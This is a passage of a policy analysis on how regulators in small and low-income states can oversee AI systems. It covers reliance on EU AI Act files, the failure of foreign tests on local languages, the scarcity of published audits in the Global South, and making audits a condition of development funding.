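The strategy can give a regulator common definitions and an argument to use with its ministers, but not powers that national law does not provide. Southern Africa's common telecom policy of 1998 also left it to national governments to act, and Allen found that few privatisations had followed.

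Regional regulators' associations, such as the Communications Regulators' Association of Southern Africa, have no power over companies either, but they are better placed to share practical work. People speak Chichewa in Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique, so the three regulators could write one set of Chichewa health questions to test chatbots and compare the answers. They could also send lenders the same questionnaire about scoring models, or lend a data scientist to a regulator whose own has resigned. These steps would need only an agreement between regulators, and the Chichewa questions would cost a few thousand dollars to write and check.

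### Accepting another country's paperwork

Reliance means basing a national decision on a test or approval by a trusted foreign or regional body. Regulators already do this for handsets. For AI, a government could require providers, through a lending licence or public contract, to hand over the file they prepare for the European Union. Under the EU's AI Act, the file for a high-risk system includes technical documentation and a signed declaration that the system meets the rules. Local staff would check that the file covers the same version and use of the system as in their country.

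Using a provider's European file is much cheaper than running a new test, but the EU's duties for loan scoring have not started yet. Because most providers will check their own systems, the file will often contain the company's claims about itself. It still has some value as evidence, because a company that gives European authorities false information risks a fine. A provider that sells only to African mobile-money companies may have no European file at all. A rule strictly requiring one would shut out that provider and let in a European one whose model nobody had tried on African customers.

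Companies may also keep separate paperwork for each market, according to an argument Christoph made in 2026 and Schwab and colleagues describe. When the EU tightened its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems for storing and handling data, and running a weaker version elsewhere made little sense. With AI, the expensive part is building the model, which can be identical everywhere. A company can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else a short summary at little extra cost.

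Schwab and colleagues also report Iradukunda's reply that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a reason to use the same safeguards worldwide, because the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for every country is expensive.

If a company trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, the refusal works in Samoa as well as in Spain. A complaints address, a log that an inspector can read and a filter that checks the user's country do not automatically extend to other countries. Small states are likely to get protections trained into the model without asking, so they should use their limited bargaining power to ask for the others. Copies of existing documents are among the easiest things for a regulator to request, though the company may say they are confidential.

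### When a foreign test misses the local population

A system that passes its tests in Europe can still fail in a country where people speak another language or live differently. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) notes that most test sets are in English and a few other widely used languages. It cites three academic audits in India, which found that commercial face and speech recognition worked much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western test data.

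A foreign approval file can greatly overstate how accurate a system is for local users. Suppose a health chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly in English and 70% in the local language, and 80% of its users write in the local language. The foreign file would show the English score of 95%, but only 75% of the answers users received would be correct.

A foreign audit can also be too general. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that a system can pass the city's overall test and still treat particular groups badly. They also report that fewer than 5% of covered employers had published an audit.

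A sensible compromise is for regulators to accept foreign evidence on security, documentation and dangerous capabilities, which vary little between countries, and to test the rest locally. They could test a chatbot with a few hundred questions in the local language. They would need to test a loan model on the lender's own records of decisions and repayments, because no foreign laboratory has the records of a farmer in Malawi who is paid once a year.

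### Fewer than twenty published audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper, which the Eticas Foundation published in July 2026, is the most detailed account of how rare such local testing is. They looked for independent audits of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in a decade, or ten to fifteen by the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

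The paper does not describe its search method, so nobody could repeat the count exactly. The count also leaves out audits that their owners kept secret. Eticas itself carried out three full audits in Latin America, and two were never published. The count is therefore better evidence of how many audits the public can read than of how many took place, but even a total several times larger would be tiny.

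In one of the unpublished audits, an outside auditor, Eticas, examined a government model that scored 3.9 million children for risk every month, using 280 pieces of information about each child and family. The developers had reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for the model. This means that, given one child whom the state later separated from their family and one whom it did not, the model ranks the first as riskier 94% of the time.

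That is less impressive than it sounds, because separation happened to only about 3 children in 1,000. At the cut-off officials used, the model caught 73% of those cases. If these rates held for all 3.9 million children, about 11,700 would be separated and the model would miss about 3,200 of them. It would flag 195,000 children, the top 5%, and only about one in 23 of them would later be separated.

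The auditors also tested five possible targets and found that the model's target was separation because the model could predict it best, not because it most closely matched the harm the state wanted to prevent. Many abused children never enter such a programme. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left them out of its training data. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

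Eticas has also done thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, Germany's development agency. Three concerned Uganda and one concerned Rwanda, both low-income states. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the advice included balancing men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing the records. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not count these as audits, but the assessments are good evidence that outsiders can evaluate AI in low-income states, at least when the developers cooperate.

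### Is money the main obstacle?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that lack of funding is the root cause of the shortage of audits, and that people will learn to audit once someone pays for audits. All their own work in these regions happened because a development bank, a development agency or a UN programme paid for it. They describe the projects as small and inexpensive but give no budgets.

The authors have an interest in this conclusion. The Eticas Foundation is the non-profit arm of Eticas, which also has a commercial arm that sells AI audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithm auditors. They disclose both facts. Their interest matters little for the count of audits, which any researcher could disprove by finding more, but it matters more for the claims that audits are cheap and that every system they examined had something worth fixing.

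The paper contains evidence that lack of money is not the only obstacle to oversight. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. It had money and skilled staff but no legal power to demand the records, which a regulator can have. The child-risk audit had funding, expertise and access, but the public learned nothing from it for six years.

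Galdon Clavell and Magaard also call state capacity the hardest constraint they encounter. A landslide warning, for example, is useful only if someone carries it to the village. This fits their funding argument if "capacity" includes both auditors, whom money can provide fairly quickly, and a government that can act on their audits, which takes much longer to build.

The regulators described earlier differ in the same way. Lack of money is an obstacle for the hypothetical small-state regulator but not for Uganda's, and a grant for auditors would not have made Liberia's operators hand over their data.

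### Audits as a condition of funding

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to put five conditions into grants, loans and contracts for AI systems:

- Pay for independent evaluation out of the project's budget, from design through use, and do more of it where a system has more power over people.
- Evaluate a system's effects on people instead of the model itself, and treat what local communities and experts report as the standard to check against.
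- Add AI risks to the checks and impact studies that funders already carry out.
- Agree in the contract to publish the results, before anyone knows what they are.
- Spend on open tests and data that do not depend on one company's model.

The paper estimates dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. It identifies none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's main rules on environmental and social harm do not mention AI. If the funders spent 1% of that money on audits costing $100,000 each, they could pay for 35 to 60 a year, more than the paper found over ten years.

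Conditions work best when money depends on them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite rules requiring researchers to make their work freely available, where compliance passed 80% after funders linked it to grant payments. Targets are weaker. The World Bank's Caribbean project aimed for four states to adopt the communications bill by June 2026, but only two had done so by November 2024, the same number as in July. The project also recorded no progress towards its target of 15% of adults having electronic money accounts, which staff planned to revise. The Bank still rated the project "moderately satisfactory". If a funder treated an audit clause like these targets, it would probably receive a late report or none.

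Funders may also be reluctant to look closely, because bad findings make their own project look like a failure. That may be why the child-risk report stayed secret. A government that dislikes the condition can seek money elsewhere or accept a technology company's free trial. A $100,000 audit would cost 2% of a $5 million project's budget but half of a $200,000 pilot's, so small projects would need a cheaper check, closer to the GIZ assessments.

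The condition would also cover only the systems that funders pay for. Those include many government systems, which telecom regulators find hardest to question, so funders could help most there. Private money usually pays for a phone company's loan model. Some development banks invest in phone companies and lenders and could ask for an audit as shareholders, but a lender without such an investor would have no reason to agree to one.

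A regulator could ask funders to add a clause requiring the auditor to give it the full report, the test code and a day of explanation. Its staff could then start at the fifth step, deciding whether the findings show that a rule was broken, even if they could never have done the test themselves. They would also have a test to repeat a year later, when the provider has changed the model and the funder has moved on to another project.
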